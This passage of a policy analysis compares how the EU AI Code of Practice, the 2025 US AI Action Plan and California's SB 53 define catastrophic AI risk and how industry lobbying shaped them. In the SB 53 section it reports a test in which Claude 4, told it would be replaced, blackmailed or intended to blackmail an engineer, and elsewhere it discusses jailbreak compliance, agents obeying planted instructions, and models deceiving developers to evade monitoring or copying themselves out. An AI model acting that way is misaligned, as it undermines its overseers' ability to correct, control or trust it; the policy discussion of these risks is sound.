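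No large developer is known to have asked the chairs to remove loss of control or manipulation, so the fact that both remained in the Code is weak evidence that the drafters resisted lobbying. It shows only that the chairs did not fully apply Google's proposed rule.

Torchio and Goodger note that the final Code also removed the third draft's commitment on whistleblower protection. This late change favored companies more clearly. The final Code dropped the separate commitment on adequacy assessments too, but signatories must still assess at least every 12 months whether their frameworks are adequate. It kept external evaluation, which companies had resisted.

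### Who signed, and why some did not

By July 30, 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page about the drafting groups. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The companies' public objections were mostly about other matters than the list of risks:

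| Company | Decision | Stated objection | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Refused | The Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the AI Act | Legal certainty and the Code's general scope |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | The copyright rules overreach, and other parts harm innovation | Copyright and the burden on developers |
| Google | Signed in full | The rules could depart from EU copyright law, slow approvals and expose trade secrets | Copyright, delay and confidentiality |

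xAI's decision is the most informative. The company accepted the chapter with all four specified risks and the duty to look for others, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta's complaint that the Code exceeded the Act could in principle include the risk list, but the company named no risk that it wanted to remove.

Meta is still subject to the Act despite refusing to sign the Code. Like any provider outside the Code, it must assess and mitigate systemic risks and show the AI Office by means other than the Code that it has done so. It is not bound by the Code's four specified risks, but Article 3(65) applies to it as it does to signatories.

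### Application since August 2025

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would not treat signatories as having broken the rules if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The European Commission said in a Q&A, last updated on July 20, 2026, that it would enforce full compliance with fines from August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply. By December 2026, the Commission had held the power to fine providers for only four months, and many older models were still in their transition period.

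The July 2026 Q&A mentions no revision of the four risks. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. It can also update the Code earlier if the technology or the risks change. The drafters could then add discrimination to the list, but they would face the same argument about what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" means.

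In a statement published with the final Code and reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs said they had written the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. To keep the chapter's scope narrow, they suggested that the Commission raise the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest it, or announce that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

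That last proposal would keep the rules from applying to small developers, but it would make the definition depend on what competitors have built. Suppose a model from 2025 can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. By 2027, dozens of models may be far more capable, so this ability would no longer be specific to the frontier. The nerve agent would be just as deadly, and more companies would offer models that could help make it.

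## US AI Action Plan: company submissions and the published plan, 2025

On February 6, 2025, the National Science Foundation published a request for information on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OSTP asked which actions should have the highest priority in the AI Action Plan that President Trump had ordered two weeks earlier. It suggested about twenty topics, including chips, energy, export controls, cybersecurity and national security. The list did not include biological weapons, loss of control, manipulation or discrimination, but respondents could raise any AI policy topic.

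Comments were due by March 15. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported a total of 8,755 that month. The White House (2025) published 10,068 comments in April. Staff had already removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request, according to NITRD, the federal technology office that hosts the comments.

Companies had no draft text to amend, so they could only try to influence which dangers the plan named and what the government would do about them.

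The closest earlier text was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day in office. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It described three dangerous abilities: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Other parts dealt with discrimination and AI-generated media. In its request, OSTP complained that the order had imposed burdensome requirements on companies, but it did not dispute the list of dangers.

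### What the companies named

The filings of OpenAI (2025), Anthropic (2025), IBM (2025) and Google (*Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology*, 2025) show most clearly what the industry wanted. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) outlined its submission in a post, *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025). For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, the table relies on two press accounts, PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Neither covers Cohere.

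| Company | Dangers named | Government testing of models | State rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CBRN, cyber; back doors and "malign influence" in foreign models | Yes, voluntary, with incentives to take part | Preempt rules on frontier model security |
| Anthropic | Biological weapons, cyber; also asks for a study of control over highly agentic models | Yes; required if evidence shows critical risks | No request |
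| Google | CBRN, cyber | Yes, voluntary | Preempt rules on frontier models |
| IBM | Bias in high-risk uses; doubts that models add to biological risk | No request; companies should test themselves voluntarily | Preempt |
| a16z | No catastrophic risk; points to existing law on fraud and civil rights | No request; opposes duties on model development | Federal lead on models; states police harmful conduct |
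| Meta | None reported | None reported | Warns that differing state rules raise costs |
| Microsoft | Deepfake fraud; wants stronger cybersecurity | None reported | None reported |
| Amazon | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Mistral | None reported | None reported | None reported |

"Preempt" here means that federal law would bar the states from regulating the subject.

The blanks in the lower rows are weak evidence of what those companies believed. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) describes the group's work as developing best practices for the most significant risks to national security and public safety. A company could leave those risks to the Forum and use its own 15 pages for electricity or copyright.

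No company in the table named loss of control as a danger. Anthropic came closest. In the last item of a list about protecting laboratories from theft, it asked the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to study what might be needed to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own. A White House reader could easily have taken this as a request about espionage. Seven months earlier, in its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic had openly listed models that act autonomously in destructive ways among the dangers a law should address.

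Google did not mention discrimination in its submission. In Brussels that winter, it had asked the chairs to move discrimination to a lower tier of the Code, but nobody in Washington had proposed a list that included discrimination, so there was nothing to remove. IBM was the only developer to discuss the subject. It wanted regulators to concentrate on "consequential decisions", such as those that affect a person's fundamental rights, and suggested voluntary impact assessments and bias testing. IBM mostly sells AI to other businesses, and its proposal would have emphasized how customers use a model.

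### Whether models add to biological risk

IBM and Anthropic disagreed about the evidence on biological weapons. In defending open models, which anyone can download, IBM argued that nobody had good evidence of the extra risks they might pose. It said the research organization RAND had found that leading models gave bad actors no biological advantage over a Google search. Opponents of SB 1047 had made similar arguments about marginal risk.

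A week later, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. It said it had found this in its own tests and confirmed it in exercises with the US and UK government institutes.

The two claims conflict less than they appear to, partly because they concern different models. RAND found no significant difference in quality between biological attack plans that teams made with and without chatbots from 2023, while Anthropic was describing a model from February 2025. Anthropic had published its test results four days before the date on IBM's letter, so IBM may not have had time to consider them. But a finding about 2023 models was already poor evidence about the models that a plan for the next several years would have to cover. Anthropic also said only that the model could help with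 some aspects of weapons development, which may still leave an amateur far from a working weapon.

Anthropic also reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's malicious purpose was obvious. Anthropic conceded that R1 itself did not have dangerous capabilities. The same tendency to answer would matter much more in a later model with more knowledge of biology.

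### Voluntary and required testing

OpenAI and Google agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to test models for these dangers, because it has expertise that companies lack, but they disagreed about whether a company could refuse testing.

OpenAI proposed that the government work with companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". A single office in the Commerce Department, perhaps a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, would be the industry's main point of contact with the federal government. Participating companies would get classified intelligence about threats, easier access to government contracts, and protection from liability. Google also wanted the Commerce Department to create voluntary evaluations. It wanted other countries to accept tests by a company's home government, so that developers would not have to repeat them in each market.

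Anthropic wrote that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required" to test for them. It did not ask for the requirement immediately, because the government first needed the staff, computers and tests to judge the evidence.

Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer that suspected its new model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus could take the model to the government and get expert help in return, or release it without government testing and give up the benefits. Anthropic's proposal would have let officials require testing if they had already seen such evidence from other models. OpenAI's version would probably attract companies that wanted federal contracts, but the companies most worried about the test results would have the most reason to avoid it.

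OpenAI stated as a principle that developers should follow "common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable when they don't. Its proposals to the White House included no way to hold a company accountable for refusing to be tested.

### Preemption and liability

OpenAI proposed federal preemption that would exempt companies in the voluntary program from state rules on frontier model security. Its example of such rules was SB 1047, although Newsom had vetoed that bill almost six months earlier. In 2024, OpenAI had argued that CBRN risks are a federal matter, but it now went further and asked the federal government to remove states' power to regulate them in exchange for companies' voluntary cooperation. It acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could remove that power.

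Google asked for preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, and IBM asked for a federal law to replace what it called a patchwork of state laws. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) also lists preemption among Google's main requests. Ramaswamy and colleagues would have let states keep punishing harmful conduct within their borders, but wanted the federal government to lead on regulating models. Anthropic, which had doubted in 2024 that Congress would act in time, did not ask for preemption.

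Google also argued that developers should not bear responsibility for "misuse by customers or end users", because the original developer often cannot see or control how others use its model. This reason fits many products built by other companies, but it is weak for a chatbot that Google runs itself. Platformer pointed out that Google's proposal would protect the company if someone used a future version of Gemini to create a novel pathogen. In 2024 Anthropic had accepted that developers should share liability for some catastrophes.

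Google's filing said that in many cases technical standards may be better than "defining specific terms or thresholds in law or policy", because standards keep up with the technology more easily. This argument is relevant to every risk definition. Legislators struggle to revise a number once it is in a statute, but a harm threshold such as $500 million in damage does not become outdated when models improve. Standards bodies also rely heavily on engineers from the companies that the standards will govern.

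### Analyses of the comments

Carvão and colleagues analyzed the responses by type of respondent, including large technology companies, venture capital firms, universities and civil society organizations. *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, by the Washington think tank American Action Forum, instead groups the comments into five themes, including "safety and security" and "ethical AI development". These headings are too broad to show whether respondents wanted the government to deal with biological weapons, stolen models or biased software.

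Platformer reported that the word "safety" appeared once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions, not at all in Meta's, and in Anthropic's only in connection with the AI Safety Institute. The count is slightly off, since OpenAI used the word at least three times, including in the institute's name. It is also a poor measure of whether a company took the dangers seriously. Google asked the government to test frontier models for CBRN and cyber risks in a passage that hardly mentions safety, and IBM used the word at least six times while arguing that the risks of open models were unproven.

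The counts do show how companies adapted their language to the new administration. Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit in February that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer described Anthropic as hiding its concerns about AI risk in the language of national security. That language easily covers a biological attack or a hacked power grid, but it tends to leave out a biased loan-screening tool and, unless a foreign power is involved, a model that resists being shut down.

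### The dangers in the plan

The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025. In the plan's introduction, the White House (2025) promised to prevent the misuse or theft of advanced AI and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks". The promise to monitor was the closest the plan came to a catch-all clause. The plan set no harm threshold because it imposed no duties that would need one.

| Danger | Biden's order, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Companies that named it |
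|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Named | Named, with explosives added | OpenAI and Google; Anthropic on biological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Loss of control | Named, as evading human control | Not named as a risk; recommends research on AI control | Anthropic, indirectly |
| Discrimination | Covered in a separate part | Not named | IBM; a16z through existing law |
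| Manipulation and misinformation | Covered AI-generated media | Names propaganda in Chinese models and faked evidence in court | OpenAI on foreign models; Microsoft on deepfake fraud |

In its main passage on frontier models, America's AI Action Plan warned that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, such as cyberattacks and help developing weapons. It assigned testing for these risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, "in partnership with" developers. CAISI would also check models from adversary countries for back doors and foreign influence.

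The plan was stricter on biosecurity, but the cost would fall on laboratories and DNA suppliers rather than AI companies. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist suppliers, and someone who got a harmful recipe from a chatbot might need to do the same. The plan would require institutions with federal research funding to use only suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it called for enforcement instead of relying on institutions to vouch for themselves. Screening would catch some misuse of AI when the person tried to order DNA. Neither OpenAI nor Google had asked for this requirement.

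The cybersecurity passages mainly concerned defense. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a center where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI-related threats, and agencies would prepare to respond to AI incidents. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, treats these measures separately from the plan's response to national security risks. The distinction is useful because a power company can improve its defenses without knowing which model an attacker used, while testing a model can reveal an ability before anyone has used it.

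The plan did not list loss of control as a danger, but it came close in a passage on research. It said that developers do not fully understand how their models work, which makes the models hard to trust where lives are at stake, and recommended a program on interpretability, control and robustness. The *2025 AI Action Plan* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, also lists interpretability among the plan's priorities. But research on control is not the same as testing each new model for the ability to escape it. A model that copied itself to outside servers without attacking anything would match neither of the dangers that the plan named for CAISI to test for.

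### The instruction on NIST's framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that companies can use voluntarily. Under the plan, NIST was to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

None of the four developers asked for this instruction in their filings. IBM had praised the framework as an effective way to promote American policy abroad and wanted the government to keep using it. Google had encouraged NIST to continue its work on standards. The instruction fits the administration's program much better. Trump's January order had called for AI free from ideological bias, and Platformer wrote that the main risk Vance described in Paris was that AI might have different values from Republicans.

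The instruction also did not ban NIST from considering discrimination. NIST could delete the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" and still keep the framework's goal that AI should be fair, with harmful bias managed. But an agency that has just received such an instruction is unlikely to develop new tests for discrimination. An employer whose hiring software rejects older applicants would still have to obey discrimination law, but would have less reason to expect NIST to help find the problem.

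### Did the comments influence the list?

The administration's earlier statements explain most of what the plan left out. Before any company had commented, officials had revoked Biden's order, attacked burdensome requirements and promised to fight ideological bias, so compulsory testing and a new federal effort against discrimination were already very unlikely. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) presented the plan as a way to secure American dominance in AI.

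The government kept testing models for weapons and cyber risks, which those statements do not explain. In March, Platformer reported that the AI Safety Institute was being gutted, and nothing in Vance's speech suggested that the administration would save it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all asked the Commerce Department to continue this testing.

The best evidence that the government listened to a company is the similarity between OpenAI's March 2025 proposal and the Commerce Department's June 3 announcement renaming the institute CAISI. OpenAI had proposed a reimagined institute in the same department that would act as a front door for industry, work with companies voluntarily, compare American technology with that of adversaries, and check foreign models for back doors or malign influence. According to the announcement, CAISI would be the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government,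 make voluntary agreements with developers, and compare American models with those of adversaries, including by looking for back doors and malign foreign influence. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The July plan repeated much of the June announcement.

So many matching details are unlikely to be a coincidence, but they concern how the institute would work more than which dangers it would cover. The institute had already signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 had made many people in Washington worry about Chinese models.

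The White House would probably have named CBRN and cyber risks even if no company had written. Both were in Biden's order and in the companies' safety frameworks, and groups outside the industry also asked for them to be included, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy organization. It is less clear why the plan left out evasion of human control. Nobody in the table asked the White House to drop it, but no company argued for keeping it, and officials who wanted risks they could demonstrate may have thought it too speculative.

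In its response to the plan, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. The two documents do overlap on sharing threat intelligence. Anthropic had asked for channels modeled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that serve sectors such as banking, and the plan proposed such a center for AI. But Anthropic wanted to connect AI laboratories with intelligence agencies, while the plan's center would mainly serve critical infrastructure. Anthropic also said that the country still needed transparency standards for AI development, and the plan did not adopt its idea that testing might become mandatory. Respondents had agreed that the government could reuse their words without attribution, so the plan's text does not show which submissions its recommendations came from.

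The plan gave companies less than they had asked for on preemption. It directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain federal funds, and directed the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state rules interfered with its work. It also said the government should not interfere with prudent state laws. Bullock, in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, doubted that the commission's power over telecommunications could support broad preemption of state AI laws. As OpenAI had noted, broad preemption would take an act of Congress. Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate had voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI rules. The administration and its allies in Congress later took up preemption again.

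### Testing since the plan

CAISI began with foreign models, publishing an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the comparison. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. These results show how easily people can misuse or hijack the models, but not whether the models knew enough to help build a weapon.

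More American developers then agreed to be tested. In May 2026, Microsoft announced agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (*Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, 2026). The agreements cover tests of Microsoft's frontier models and safeguards, and aim to reduce national security risks and large-scale public safety risks. Google and xAI also agreed to testing before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft said the tests might help prevent AI-driven cyberattacks, for example. Large-scale public safety risks are a broader category than the dangers named in the plan, and could include loss of control if both sides wanted to test for it.

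Progress on DNA screening was slower. In May 2025, before the plan was published, Trump ordered OSTP to revise the existing federal rules within 90 days, but OSTP missed that deadline.

All of the testing agreements are voluntary, as OpenAI and Google had wanted. In a November 2025 report on the government's readiness for AI risks, the think tank CNAS (2025) warned that voluntary information-sharing between laboratories and the government already faced hurdles and would probably be insufficient as companies came to have more to lose from openness. A developer that found an alarming ability shortly before a major release would have the most to lose, and the plan would not require it to tell CAISI.

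## SB 53: how the definition of catastrophic risk changed in 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group, which published its final report on June 17, 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticized SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Wiener based SB 53 on the report. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk changed substantially between the July 8 version and the last amendments on September 5.

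### The Working Group on marginal risk

The Working Group advised policymakers to "center their calculus around the marginal risk", meaning the risk that AI models add beyond what older tools such as search engines already allow. Wiener had found this idea hard to put into legal language in 2024.

The group also found that evidence on two risks had grown since the draft report in March: models helping novices with CBRN weapons, and loss of control. Wiener quoted this finding in a press release on the California State Senate website. Much of the evidence came from AI companies. In its July analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) repeated two examples from the report. Google had written that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold, and that a revision within months might significantly help with high-impact cyberattacks. OpenAI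 had written in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Both companies were forecasting what later models might do, not saying that an existing model could already do it.

The committee added other examples, some of them weaker. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and to get detailed protocols for making them. The committee mentioned no comparison group that had only a search engine, so the exercise is poor evidence of marginal risk. On loss of control, the committee cited an experiment in which Anthropic told its Claude 4 model that an engineer who was having an affair would soon replace it. In July the committee wrote that the model blackmailed the engineer, but by September it wrote only that the model intended to.

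Some commenters on the group's March draft said that outside evaluation of AI models was still immature. The group's summary doesn't name them, so readers cannot tell whether any company asked for the marginal risk test.

The test nevertheless gave the industry one of its best arguments against the July text. Committee staff wrote that the bill's definition served the test. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) disagreed in a July 12 letter, which the committee quoted at length. The coalition pointed out that people already use ordinary computers to disrupt critical infrastructure with ransomware. It was right that the definition did not serve the test, because the July 8 text did not compare AI with existing tools or exclude information that anyone could look up.

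### Three versions of the definition

The table compares the July 8 text, the version of July 17 after the committee's amendments, and the September 5 text.

| Part of the definition | July 8 | July 17 | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Any foundation model from a developer that has trained one with more than 10^26 operations | Same, if the developer's revenue exceeds $100 million | Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
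| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 people | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Same, but lost equity value does not count |
| Number of events | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Same | "Single incident" |
| CBRN weapons | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one | Same | Same |
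| Cyberattacks | "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | Same | Cyberattack by the model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Other crimes by the model | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with limited human intervention | Same crimes, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
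| Loss of control | Evading the control of the developer or user | Same | Same |
| Exclusions | None | None | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on September 29, has the same definition as the September 5 text. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) also lists amendments on September 2, so some of the changes in the last column may date from then.

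Both July versions had a separate term, "dangerous capability", for the four kinds of danger. A model that could help with small cyberattacks would have had a dangerous capability even if nobody thought it could do a billion dollars of damage. The July 17 text added a requirement that developers publish their thresholds for both dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risk. The September text merged the two terms, and developers now need thresholds only for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

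The law's whistleblower chapter repeats the definition but applies it to every foundation model that a frontier developer makes, including those below the computing threshold. An engineer responsible for catastrophic risks is therefore legally protected when warning the state about a dangerous small model, even though the company does not have to publish anything about that model.

### The changes of July 17

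The first amendments widened the bill's scope by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. If a model helped someone release a nerve agent that seriously injured 70 commuters, the July 17 text would have covered the attack, but the July 8 text would not.

The number had little scientific basis. At a hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Wiener that a hundred "seems like a lot" and that she did not know where it came from. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later told the San Francisco Public Press that "we had to pick a number." The newspaper reported that the number changed to 50 in September, but the Business Software Alliance (BSA) had already quoted 50 in its August 21 letter. None of the trade associations' known letters had asked for a different number.

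The July amendments also replaced "serious or violent felony" with murder and assault in the list of crimes. This probably narrowed the definition a little. If a model used a drone to burn down an empty refinery, that would be arson, which is a serious felony in California but not one of the four crimes on the new list. The committee gave no reason for the change.

July went mostly badly for the industry. The same amendments required developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2030 and to tell the state when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds. The coalition's letter was only a few days old, and none of its main objections to the definition had yet led to a change.

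### A cyberattack that people direct

By September 5, the drafters had made the most important narrowing, rewriting the item on cyberattacks. Suppose a gang chooses a company that processes card payments for thousands of shops, then asks a frontier model to find a flaw in the company's software and write code to exploit it. The gang's members test the code, choose the day, run the attack and adjust it as the company responds, causing $2 billion in damage.

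Under both July texts, this attack would have counted as a catastrophic harm, because the model assisted in a cyberattack, its code materially contributed to the damage, and the damage was over $1 billion. Under the September text it does not count, because people directed the attack from start to finish. The definition's other items do not cover it either. The gang used no CBRN weapon, and theft and extortion now count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The model also did not evade its users' control, since it did what they wanted. Even if the gang had to trick it into ignoring its safety training, it was the gang, not the model, that got around the developer's controls.

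The result would be the same if the gang had attacked hospitals and 80 patients had died. SB 53 would not require the developer to assess this kind of attack beforehand or to report it afterwards.

If the gang instead gave an AI agent a list of targets and went away for a month, the attack would be covered. Many real cases will fall in between. A gang might check in once a week, or approve each target but none of the technical steps. The law does not define how much supervision is "meaningful". BSA had complained in August that the bill gave developers no measurable threshold for assessing a model, and the new wording does not provide one either.

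CalChamber's coalition objected to the old wording on the grounds that widely available software can already "assist in a cyberattack". The complaint was reasonable, because the phrase set no minimum for how much help the model had to give. Requiring a material contribution only partly solved this problem, because an ordinary programming tool can also contribute materially to an attack.

But the drafters could have addressed this complaint with a smaller change. SB 53 required "expert-level assistance" for CBRN weapons, and the final text of SB 1047 had required "precise instructions" for a cyberattack. Either phrase would have excluded trivial help while still covering the attack on the payment company. Instead, the drafters made coverage depend on whether the model acted independently. They seem to have adapted another phrase from SB 1047, which had covered crimes that a model committed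 with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". SB 53 replaced "limited" with "no meaningful" and applied the phrase to cyberattacks as well.

In July, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained why the bill included cyberattacks: a large attack once required a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write the malware. The committee repeated the passage in its September analysis, although the bill no longer covered a model that only wrote malware for someone else to use. A defender of the change could argue that hackers have always existed, and that what is new about AI is an attack without a hacker. This argument fits the marginal risk test if a model only saves skilled criminals some time, but much less well if, as the committee feared, it lets unskilled criminals do what only experts could do before.

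Wiener's explanation of the bill did not quite match the new text either. When a member asked him at the September 11 hearing what the worst scenario was, he mentioned models that "make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The amendments had taken out the case where a model makes this easier for human attackers.

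### One incident or several

The July texts counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the September text counts only harm from a single incident. If a model, acting entirely by itself, broke into 300 companies over a year and did $5 million of damage to each, the total would be $1.5 billion. Under the July wording, a court could have treated the break-ins as one scheme, but under the current law the developer can argue that there were 300 incidents, each far below the threshold.

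CalChamber's coalition had called the July wording "contradictory" because it listed both a single incident and a scheme. These were alternatives, so they did not contradict each other, but the coalition was right that including schemes greatly extended the definition. In 2024, it had not asked for SB 1047 to be limited to single incidents.

"Incident" is still open to interpretation. If one piece of malicious code spreads by itself to 10,000 firms in a weekend, most people would probably call it one incident. It is less clear whether a poisoner who uses a model's recipe in three cities over three weeks has caused one incident or three.

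### The new exclusions

The exclusion for public information is the part of the law closest to the Working Group's marginal risk test. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". For example, the risk from a chatbot reciting a page of a chemistry textbook does not count.

Under this wording, a developer cannot cite a rival's chatbot as the public source, which solves a problem the committee had noticed in SB 1047. Because the information must be public in a "substantially similar form", a model's expert synthesis of scattered papers still counts toward catastrophic risk, as it did under the final SB 1047.

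In another respect, SB 53's exclusion favors developers more than the one in the final SB 1047, which applied only if an ordinary person could reasonably access the information. SB 53 does not mention ordinary people, so its exclusion could cover a complete protocol in an obscure public archive that only a specialist would know how to find.

The exclusion also applies only to information. A cyberattack by an AI agent still counts even if existing software could have carried it out.

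A second exclusion removes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which largely covers the military use that Anthropic had wanted to exclude from SB 1047. A third removes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. It changes little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

The last exclusion, added by September, is for lost equity value. In July the drafters had defined property as "tangible or intangible", which could include shares. Under the September wording, if an AI agent did $40 million of damage to a bank's computers and the bank's market value fell by $3 billion on the news, only the $40 million and any other direct losses would count. The committee mentioned this change but did not explain it, and the known letters from trade associations do not ask for it.

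### Fewer incidents to report

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The July text defined these more broadly than catastrophic risk, so that developers would report warning signs before a disaster. The September text removed or limited most of those signs.

| Event | Reportable on July 17? | Reportable on September 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorized access to a model's weights | Yes | Only if death or bodily injury results |
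| Developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this | Yes | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model reaches one of the developer's danger thresholds for the first time | Yes | No |
| A catastrophic risk results in harm | Yes | Yes |

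Weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model turns inputs into outputs. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's knowledge. BSA had objected that the July wording would require a report even when an employee got access to the weights through a clerical error and changed nothing. Such a report would have been pointless, but the drafters could have excluded harmless accidents and still required developers to report deliberate theft. Under the final text, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would not have to tell the state unless someone got hurt.

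Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that a stolen model probably still has some safeguards, but someone who fully controls it "can train those away". A report made after a stolen model has contributed to a death is of little use for prevention. New York's RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's decision, was broader and would have required reports of incidents that showed an increased risk of harm.

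The change to loss-of-control reporting matters less for very large losses. If a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $300 million worth of customer data, the developer no longer has to report it. The developer would still have to report a $1.3 billion loss, because harm that large counts as catastrophic.

The whistleblower chapter still counts a theft of model weights that leads only to property damage as a critical safety incident. In that chapter, the term only helps determine which employees are protected and does not add to what the company must report. The difference may be left over from an earlier draft.

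### What the trade associations asked for

The July 12 letter from CalChamber's coalition is the closest known match to the September changes. The coalition, which included TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), took an "oppose unless amended" position. BSA and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright.

| Objection or request about the definitions | Who made it | Result by September 5 |
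|---|---|---|
| "Scheme, or course of conduct" is too broad | CalChamber coalition | Deleted |
| "Assist in a cyberattack" is too broad | CalChamber coalition, BSA | Deleted |
| "Limited human intervention" covers existing software | CalChamber coalition | Replaced by a stricter test |
| Overlapping terms are confusing | CalChamber coalition | "Dangerous capability" merged into "catastrophic risk" |
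| Exclude public data, federal operations and nonmaterial contributions | CalChamber coalition | Added |
| Exclude blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats | CalChamber coalition | Kept, but only without meaningful human oversight |
| "Materially contribute" is too broad | BSA | Kept |
| "Evade" control is too broad or abstract | BSA, Chamber of Progress | Kept |
| Incident definition is too broad | CalChamber coalition, BSA | Narrowed |

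The coalition put six of its requests into one sentence, as examples of what a more focused bill would leave out. Three became exclusions, and the other three stayed in the definition in a much narrower form. Drafters working only from the Working Group's report might well have added an exclusion for public information, but the report's marginal risk test does not explain one for the federal government.

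The coalition's September letter also suggests that it got much of what it wanted. In the letter, as the committee quoted it, the coalition thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and no longer objected to the list of dangers. Its remaining objections were about smaller developers, models that other companies had modified, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties. It did argue that the phrase "specific and substantial danger" in the whistleblower rules was too subjective.

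BSA's August letter probably had less influence on the definition, because its successful objection to "assist in" repeated one the coalition had made in July. BSA was alone, or nearly alone, in objecting to "materially contribute" and "evade," and both objections failed.

The drafters never explained why they kept loss of control. The Working Group had said that the evidence for it was growing, and the legislature named it in the bill's findings, so deleting it would have been hard to reconcile with the report the bill was supposed to follow. Keeping it also burdens developers less than it may seem, because under the bill a model that evades control poses a catastrophic risk only if this could foreseeably lead to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The EU Code's final text has no such requirement.

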